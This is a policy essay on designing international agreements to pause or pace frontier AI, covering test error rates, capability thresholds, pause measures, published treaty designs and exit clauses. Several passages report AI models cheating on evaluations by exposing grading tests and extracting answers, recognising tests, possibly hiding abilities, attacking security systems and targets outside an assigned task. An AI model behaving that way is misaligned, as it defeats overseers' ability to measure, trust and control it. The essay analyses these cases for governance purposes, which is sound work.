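Incident counts arrive late, and small ones vary by chance. If escapes happen at a steady average of three a year, about one year in twelve will have six or more. A treaty that restricted whichever country reported the most incidents would also punish countries for looking hard for them. Counts are more useful as a check on the other indicators, since a serious incident with a model that passed its tests means the tests missed something.

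Expert judgement addresses the risk itself. Other industries quantify risk. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Aviation has decades of data to support such figures, while risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them. Governments or companies would first state how much risk they accept. Experts would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high, which becomes the capability threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly starts with a stated risk tolerance and derives measurable indicators from it.

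### How errors add up

Any test will sometimes be wrong. As an invented example, suppose developers finish 20 frontier models a year, and one of them is dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

In an average year the test raises 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alarms and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones. About half of all alarms are false, even though the test sounds accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. The effect of adding a second, independent test with the same error rates depends on whether the treaty requires both tests to flag a model or only one.

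| Rule | True alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are true | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% | 10% |
| Two tests, both must flag | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% | 19% |
| Two tests, either may flag | 0.99 | 1.85 | 35% | 1% |

Requiring both tests to flag a model nearly eliminates false alarms, but the tests then miss a dangerous model about once every five years instead of once every ten. The right choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads only to more testing, governments can tolerate many false ones and should act when either test flags a model. If it stops a company's main product for months, they will probably insist that both tests flag the model first.

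The share of alarms that are true also rises as more models become dangerous. If five of the 20 models were dangerous, the single test would raise 4.5 true alarms and 0.75 false ones, so 86% of its alarms would be true. A rule that seems to trigger action too easily today could be reasonable in a few years, even if the test does not improve.

All these figures for two tests hold only if the tests fail for different reasons. Two institutes that use the same tasks and the same harness will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

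### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the Hugging Face breach the following month. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks. It used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time.

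Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

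If a treaty had set a threshold of 40 hours, Sol would have been far below or far above it, depending on a scoring rule that the negotiators might never have discussed. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it had in effect replaced the measurement with expert judgement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

A technical annex that adopted METR's usual rule of counting every cheating attempt as a failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The annex should instead allow a third result, "undetermined", for cases where the confidence interval spans the threshold or where reasonable scoring rules put the model on different sides of it. The developer would then have to submit the model for new tests by a deadline. Without this duty, a developer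 could benefit when a model's cheating makes its ability hard to measure.

### When a model recognises the test

Cheating usually raises a score, but a model that recognises a test can also lower its score by hiding an ability, or behave better than it otherwise would. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them.

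This would change the calculation, because the tests' errors would no longer be independent. Suppose half of all dangerous models recognised every test and passed it. The single test in the invented example would then catch 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%. Adding a second test and acting on either alarm would raise that only to 49.5%, because the models that recognised the first test would also recognise the second.

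A good test result can be hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up tests that gave models a very difficult hacking task and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be right, but Astra could also have scored zero because it had learned to avoid detection. METR had raised this possibility in June, when it wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer visible faults.

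A treaty should therefore allow a bad test result alone to trigger a duty, but require more than a good result to end it. Evaluators would also need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the company's own staff use the model and how it behaves on real work. METR notes that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot provide this evidence, because collecting it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

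### Astra crosses the Critical line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

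OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that it had. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

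No single score decided the matter, and somebody has to interpret words in the definition such as "many" and "hardened". A treaty could still copy the order of events, in which OpenAI gave the warning 25 days before it was sure. A duty to take precautions that begins when a developer can no longer rule out a danger leaves time to prepare, whereas waiting for proof may not.

OpenAI released Astra that month after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release without preventing it, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the restrictions on the model's strongest features.

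The threshold soon covered a widely available model as well as a restricted one. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a second Critical model to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education users and to developers, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra, so the release was not necessarily reckless. But Critical is the higher of the framework's two levels, so a later model that was ten times as good at hacking would get the same classification. A treaty with a single threshold would have the same defect once most frontier models had passed it, so the parties would need a series of thresholds and a quick way to add more.

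### Who declares a trigger met

OpenAI made the Astra decision itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A developer has the most information and has it first, and OpenAI declared the threshold met when it could have kept quiet. But OpenAI had also written the threshold, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the line. The revision may make the rules stricter, but a foreign government would have no say in it.

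OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed threshold. This would usefully put the burden of proof on the developer. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

A national institute could check a developer's verdict if it had a legal right to the evidence. METR had no such right when it tested Sol. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR cautions the public against treating its evaluation as formal oversight. A national institute would have more power but would answer to a government that may want its own companies to win. Rivals would probably doubt its finding that a domestic model was safe, although they would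 probably believe a finding that one was dangerous.

An international expert panel would be more credible to rivals, provided its members could see confidential results and decide quickly. Expert panels do not always decide quickly. The committee advising the WHO on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The WHO declared one a week later.

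The parties could also vote on each case, but that would be slow, and governments would be voting on their own companies. In an agreement between only the United States and China, each would have a veto. Votes are better suited to setting the thresholds beforehand, when nobody knows whose model will cross them first. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the same reasoning favours having governments set the thresholds. The panel would then only have to decide whether a particular model had crossed one.

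A trigger could also be automatic, so that a score above the threshold creates the duty without further decision. Nobody could then avoid the duty by arguing over an inconvenient result, and each side would know what the other had to do. But a false alarm would also set off an automatic trigger, and people change their behaviour as they approach one. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before the cut-off, the markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. A developer close to a compute threshold might likewise rush to finish a training run before inspectors arrived.

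A discretionary trigger would let experts deal sensibly with a result like Sol's, but it would also let them put off a decision for months while a powerful government lobbied them.

The World Trade Organization combines the two approaches. If no party appeals, a dispute panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. In an AI treaty, one alarm could automatically trigger a second test and a short delay in the model's release. If the second test also flagged the model, heavier duties would take effect after a fixed number of days unless the expert panel found an error. With the invented error rates above, the first step would happen about twice a year and the second a little less than once a year. In about 94% of the second-step cases, the model would be dangerous.

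## What a pause could require

A treaty also has to specify what a developer must stop doing once a model crosses a threshold. People use "pause" to mean different measures, so they can endorse the same proposal without agreeing on what developers should stop doing. In September 2026, Elon Musk backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "pace" AI development. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under his version, companies would keep building better models at the same speed but release them later.

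### Five measures

| Measure | What stops | What stays allowed | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | Release to the next group of users, until evidence from the last group is in | Training, research, internal use, and use by groups already admitted | Accidents inside the company; theft of weights; misuse by early users |
| Stop to deployment | All use of a model outside the company | Training, research and internal use | Accidents inside the company; theft of weights |
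| Stop to training above a compute limit | New training runs above the limit | Smaller runs, research, and use of existing models | Existing models; better methods that get more from the permitted compute |
| Stop to research | Listed kinds of work on more capable AI | Use of existing models; research outside the list | Existing models; secret research; larger runs with known methods |
| Pacing | Progress above an agreed rate | Training, research and deployment within that rate | Every danger of continued progress, but later |

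Both limits on deployment have precedents from 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found abilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on two Anthropic models. Anthropic had suspended those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Neither limit affects what a company does with a model internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a prototype that OpenAI had not released, so a ban on deployment would not have prevented the test.

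Companies also use unreleased models to do AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk that someone misuses a model that speeds up AI progress and so obtains other powerful models unsafely. Stopping deployment could make this more likely, because a company that cannot sell access to its best model has spare chips, which it can use to run thousands of copies of the model to design a successor. International scientists have called for a red line under which no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval. To enforce that red line, a treaty would have to limit internal use expressly.

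A limit on training compute prevents some dangerous models from being built. But it doesn't affect models that already exist, which is why its supporters want it soon. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires monitoring far more computers.

A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. By one estimate from historical trends, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years developers could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10^25. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore slow AI progress without stopping it. To stop it, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year or halt the research that improves the algorithms.

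Halting research is the most intrusive of the five measures and probably the hardest to police, since researchers can develop a new training method with little equipment. It also needs a boundary between banned and permitted work, but a technique that makes models cheaper to train is useful both to a hospital and to a company trying to build the world's most capable model.

### Four designs

Four published designs combine these measures differently. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is a scheme for AI developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much stricter agreement, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),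 a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

| Design | Who is bound | What triggers it | What stops | Who decides |
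|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Pausing | Frontier developers | Failed tests for dangerous capabilities | Further development or deployment of the model | The test results |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States, including the US and China | A finding that a model above a compute threshold poses unacceptable risk | Development of that model | AI safety institutes; states enforce |
| MIRI draft | A coalition of states led by the US and China | Nothing further: the limits apply from the start | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | A US–China Executive Council, which can admit others |
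| Plan A | The US and China; other countries join with little real vote | A model reaching the current capability ceiling | Training beyond the ceiling, which stays fixed from 2035 to 2040 | The US and Chinese governments |

Coordinated Pausing is the easiest proposal to start, because companies could adopt it without waiting for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues place it among the proposals in which tests for dangerous capabilities determine whether a developer may continue with a model. These capabilities may include hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and AI development.

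A pause works only if rivals stop together, because a company that stops alone loses customers to those that don't. But an agreement between competitors to hold back products can breach competition law. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A treaty could solve this by requiring each state to permit the coordination, or by making the pause compulsory.

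### The conditional treaty and the burden of proof

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a model that crosses the compute threshold would be audited, but its developer would not automatically have to stop training. National AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would test the model at intervals during training, with some access to its inner workings. Other auditors would examine the company's security and safety culture. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

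Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set the compute threshold. The thresholds in other proposals for international agreements that they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest would regulate models trained with about a three-hundredth of the compute used for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Several of those proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory. That seems right for a treaty about accidents, since a model can escape from an international laboratory too.

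The treaty's central clause needs redrafting because it contains two different tests. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. The tests give different results whenever the evidence is unclear, as it was when METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's development would have had to wait under the first test but would have continued under the second.

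Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger. He therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil reply that developers should have to provide evidence that their systems are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, although they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

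Who has the burden of proof matters more than the compute threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. If institutes literally had to be convinced that a model was safe, they could approve almost no frontier model, and the conditional treaty would work as a ban. A workable compromise would give developers the burden of proof for a short list of abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and give the institutes the burden for everything else.

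### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban all large training runs, which avoids the problem of judging individual models. States would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used about 38 times the upper limit, so the draft would push new training well below the scale companies had already reached. People could keep using existing models.

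The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equivalent power, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, someone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster of 16 could break the monitoring rule in about a week, by reaching 10^22 FLOP, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 and break the ban on training.

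The research ban is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons to do it here. First, steady improvement in algorithms would erode the compute limits. Second, some discoveries arrive suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, someone might find a way to build AI with so few chips that limits on chips wouldn't catch it. The ban would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work.

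They expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly decades, and concede that no government is ready to sign. They therefore propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, much as past arms control developed.

Introducing the agreement in stages conflicts with the draft's reasoning. Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and they argue against waiting because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. But a staged agreement lets companies keep developing AI until the later stages take effect. By July 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic was already producing 80% of its code with its own coding agent. Writing code is only part of research, so AI may not yet be able to automate the whole process. Still, with AI already writing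 this much code, the compute limits should probably come early in the sequence, even if they start out generous and the parties tighten them later.

### Plan A

Plan A allows much more progress. In the scenario, the United States and China first agree on joint control of AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train better models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached about the level of the best human experts. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its view, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

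During the pause, governments and companies would use the permitted AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones reliably do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the plan is meant to keep this work safe without assuming that the AIs are trustworthy. (Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, but speaks for himself.) Guards and narrow network connections would keep the AIs inside the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and humans would investigate anything suspicious. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the limit on AI capability has to stay below that level.

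Scher and colleagues had already argued against relying on AI to solve alignment. Early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to get honest work from systems whose motives they could not check. Scher and colleagues call the approach an irresponsible gamble, though they accept that it might work if companies were far more careful than they are now.

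Alexander answers that a longer halt is also a gamble, mainly because treaties collapse. The START agreements limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before trouble began. A long halt also gives a hidden project more time, and chips and algorithms keep improving until a dangerous AI needs only a university's computers.

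History supports Alexander on how long treaties last. But Plan A would leave the parties worse off if it failed halfway. If the MIRI agreement collapsed after six years, governments would have roughly the models they started with, plus whatever secret research had produced. If Plan A collapsed in 2036, both sides would have AI as good as the best human experts and large data centres in which to improve it. The choice therefore depends on how stable a US–China agreement would be and how much the stronger AIs would help with alignment. The AI Futures Project is itself unsure, and includes a longer halt, Plan S, as an option that "might even be better than Plan A".

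### The pacing proposals

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 signed, and Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among them. They wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

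The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signatories asked for a way to slow AI research but did not say when to use it. That probably helped them collect so many signatures, and it makes the letter weak evidence that AI researchers want a slowdown now.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets outside their assigned task. He thought slowing down might add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and that this could greatly reduce the risk.

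The Indian Express sets out his three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and can report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

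Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither commitment slows AI development. An evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast only if someone has defined "too fast", which the second step covers. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary actions towards them.

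A treaty on pacing AI development would need a numerical limit. The parties could limit how much training compute grows each year, which inspectors could check, but better algorithms would still let capabilities grow faster than compute. They could instead raise a capability ceiling on a schedule, as in Plan A. Capability is the right thing to limit, but measuring it depends on tests that developers can game and models may recognise. The simplest rule would be a minimum interval, for example four months of testing between the end of a model's training and its first use inside the company. This would guarantee time for evaluation and cover internal use, which most rules on release do not. It would not limit how much each model improves on the last, so a company might respond by making fewer and larger jumps.

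### Three hard cases

A treaty's definitions become less clear when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on a billion tokens of medical notes. By the usual estimate, this takes 6 × 405 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If only the new training counts, the hospital is below even the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. If the model's whole training history counts, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the hospital has broken the ban.

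Counting only new training would burden the hospital less but leaves a large gap. A developer could train Llama 3.1 on another 400 billion tokens before reaching 10^24 FLOP, and further training can add serious abilities. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether thresholds should include compute used after the main training run. Scher and colleagues list a fine-tuning breakthrough among the discoveries that would threaten their agreement. A treaty could count only new training but set a much lower limit for work on models that already exceed the cap, and require new tests when a developer passes that lower limit. Plan A avoids the problem of which compute to count because it limits a model's capability, however the developer achieved it.

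A second difficulty arises if a researcher discovers an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given ability. A model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP now needs 7.5 × 10^24. If the conditional treaty requires audits above 10^25 FLOP, this model is exempt until the institutes lower the threshold. For this reason, some researchers recommend revising compute thresholds every couple of months.

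Under the MIRI draft, the discovery would itself be banned research, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The draft includes these rules because better algorithms would weaken its limit on chip clusters. If algorithms improved threefold every year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after the second year to give the same protection. After three years, a single chip would exceed the limit, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers.

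Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research. The new algorithm would then give nobody a lasting lead, which would reduce the incentive to look for it, but hidden projects could also read about it. In a discussion of the announcement, one critic proposed criminal penalties for publishing advanced AI research, with American and Chinese officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims. Another participant asked what would stop either government from covertly using the secret, since both would know it.

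Publication is tolerable for small improvements, because the parties can offset them by lowering a cap. Neither rule is adequate for a sudden, very large improvement. A treaty could at least require the discoverer to report it confidentially to a joint body before publishing, so that the parties have time to change their limits.

Published weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are above the threshold at which the draft would ban new training, and anyone can keep a copy. Because gpt-oss-120B runs on a single H100, the limit of 16 chips would not stop anyone from running it. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, or improve its performance with a better harness.

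With such models, a treaty can only limit large-scale use and forbid the publication of stronger ones. A publication ban would hurt DeepSeek, which builds its reputation on open models, more than Anthropic, which publishes none. The ban becomes less useful with each powerful model that a company publishes before the treaty takes effect.

### Forgone benefits

Amodei opened his essay with the strongest reason against his own proposal, which is that during each year of delay people would die of diseases AI could have cured. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

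Supporters of a pause reply that people can enjoy these benefits only if the technology does not first cause a disaster. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. Alexander goes further, claiming that Plan A would bring cures for cancer by 2035 and more growth than most opponents of a slowdown expect without one. The MIRI draft accepts a greater loss of benefits, and points to the existing models and narrow applications that would remain available.

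Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on its length, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that the delayed AI would have prevented a third of those deaths. A two-year delay would then result in 40 million additional deaths, equal to about 0.5% of the people now alive. If only people now alive are counted, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. A 30-year halt would result in 600 million additional deaths and would have to reduce the risk by more than seven points. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the total risk at around 10%, so a halt that long would have to remove nearly three-quarters of it.

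These figures leave out future generations, and counting them would make a long halt much easier to justify. The figures also leave out the people whom existing AI could still help during a pause. But they suggest that even a modest estimate of the risk would justify Amodei's year or two, while justifying a halt of decades would take either a high estimate of the risk or great confidence that the time would solve the problem.

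### The lost lead

Opponents in Washington worry most that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues agree that it would if the United States stopped alone, and estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to do so. They also concede that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead. They reply that neither country gains from winning a race to build something that kills everyone, but this persuades only those who already think the danger is real. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

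Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and protect American models against theft, so that democracies could slow down and still keep their lead. This is coherent as a policy for one side. It has a drawback as the basis for a treaty, because the third step requires China's signature and the Chinese government would see the restrictions as the plan's real purpose. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

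Plan A offers China an enforced tie while China is behind. Alexander considers this a reason for Beijing to accept, but it is equally a reason for Washington to refuse. The scenario addresses this problem by assuming that the American president is wise.

### Concentration of power

A pause also gives power to whoever administers it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, is winning the race. A company in that position gains if everyone else has to slow down, whatever its chief executive's motives. Any cap on new training leaves the best models with the companies that already have them and prevents newcomers from catching up.

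This objection applies more to industry agreements than to treaties, in which governments would set the limits. But treaties concentrate power too. Under the MIRI draft, the council would begin with two governments, which would track chips, monitor training runs and keep watch on researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

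They compare the draft with an unrestricted race. It would look less favourable beside the conditional treaty, which would not require monitoring individual researchers. Plan A spreads access more widely. Companies would make the permitted models available worldwide, and other countries would receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Those countries would still have almost no say over the ceiling, which the United States and China would set.

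## How a pause would end

Before accepting a limit on AI training, a government will want to know how long the limit would last and how it could withdraw. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI will be may refuse to join an agreement that is too hard to leave, or may join and later cheat. But if leaving is too easy, the other parties gain little from its promise, because it could stay only until it was ready to race.

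Most proposals for a pause focus on the restrictions and include little about lifting them. Lennart Finke tries to fill this gap in the July 2026 workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

### The ways out, and the default rules

When a relaxation condition is met, the limits loosen but the agreement continues. For example, a cap on training compute might rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Termination ends the agreement for every party, and expiry is termination on a date set in advance. If one party withdraws, the others remain bound, although in a treaty between only the United States and China, one withdrawal would end the agreement.

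The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has default rules for ending or leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, states can do either in the way the treaty's text allows, or at any time if every party consents. If the text has no exit clause, Article 56 generally forbids a state to leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, the state must give 12 months' notice. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

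Article 62 allows an exception when circumstances change fundamentally. A state must show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms what it still has to do. This is very hard to show. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this exception to end a treaty on Danube dams, even though communism had collapsed since Hungary signed it.

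Finke thinks Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. It probably wouldn't, because the article covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators already foresee this one, as his paper shows. They would need to write an exit clause for it.

### How earlier treaties handled exit

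Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment, along with the successors to START.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936 at least | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
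| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, extendable by up to five | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
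| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |

None of these treaties defines the conditions that would fulfil its purpose. Some have an end date that applies whether or not the danger has passed. The exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early. An AI agreement that ended once the parties met agreed safety conditions would therefore have little precedent.

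Several of the arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the state itself judges whether they have. Leaving can also be much easier than joining. The Senate had to approve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without a vote in Congress.

A notice period gives the other parties time to persuade a departing party to stay. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice (not six, as Finke states). North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. When it withdrew again ten years later, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A party can also violate an agreement without withdrawing, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly made biological weapons while party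 to the convention banning them.

### Four tests of a good condition

Finke judges the possible conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies have money at stake and try to meet it on paper
- **Verifiability:** whether all parties can tell, from evidence they trust, that someone has met it
- **Sovereignty:** whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes
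- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
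| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

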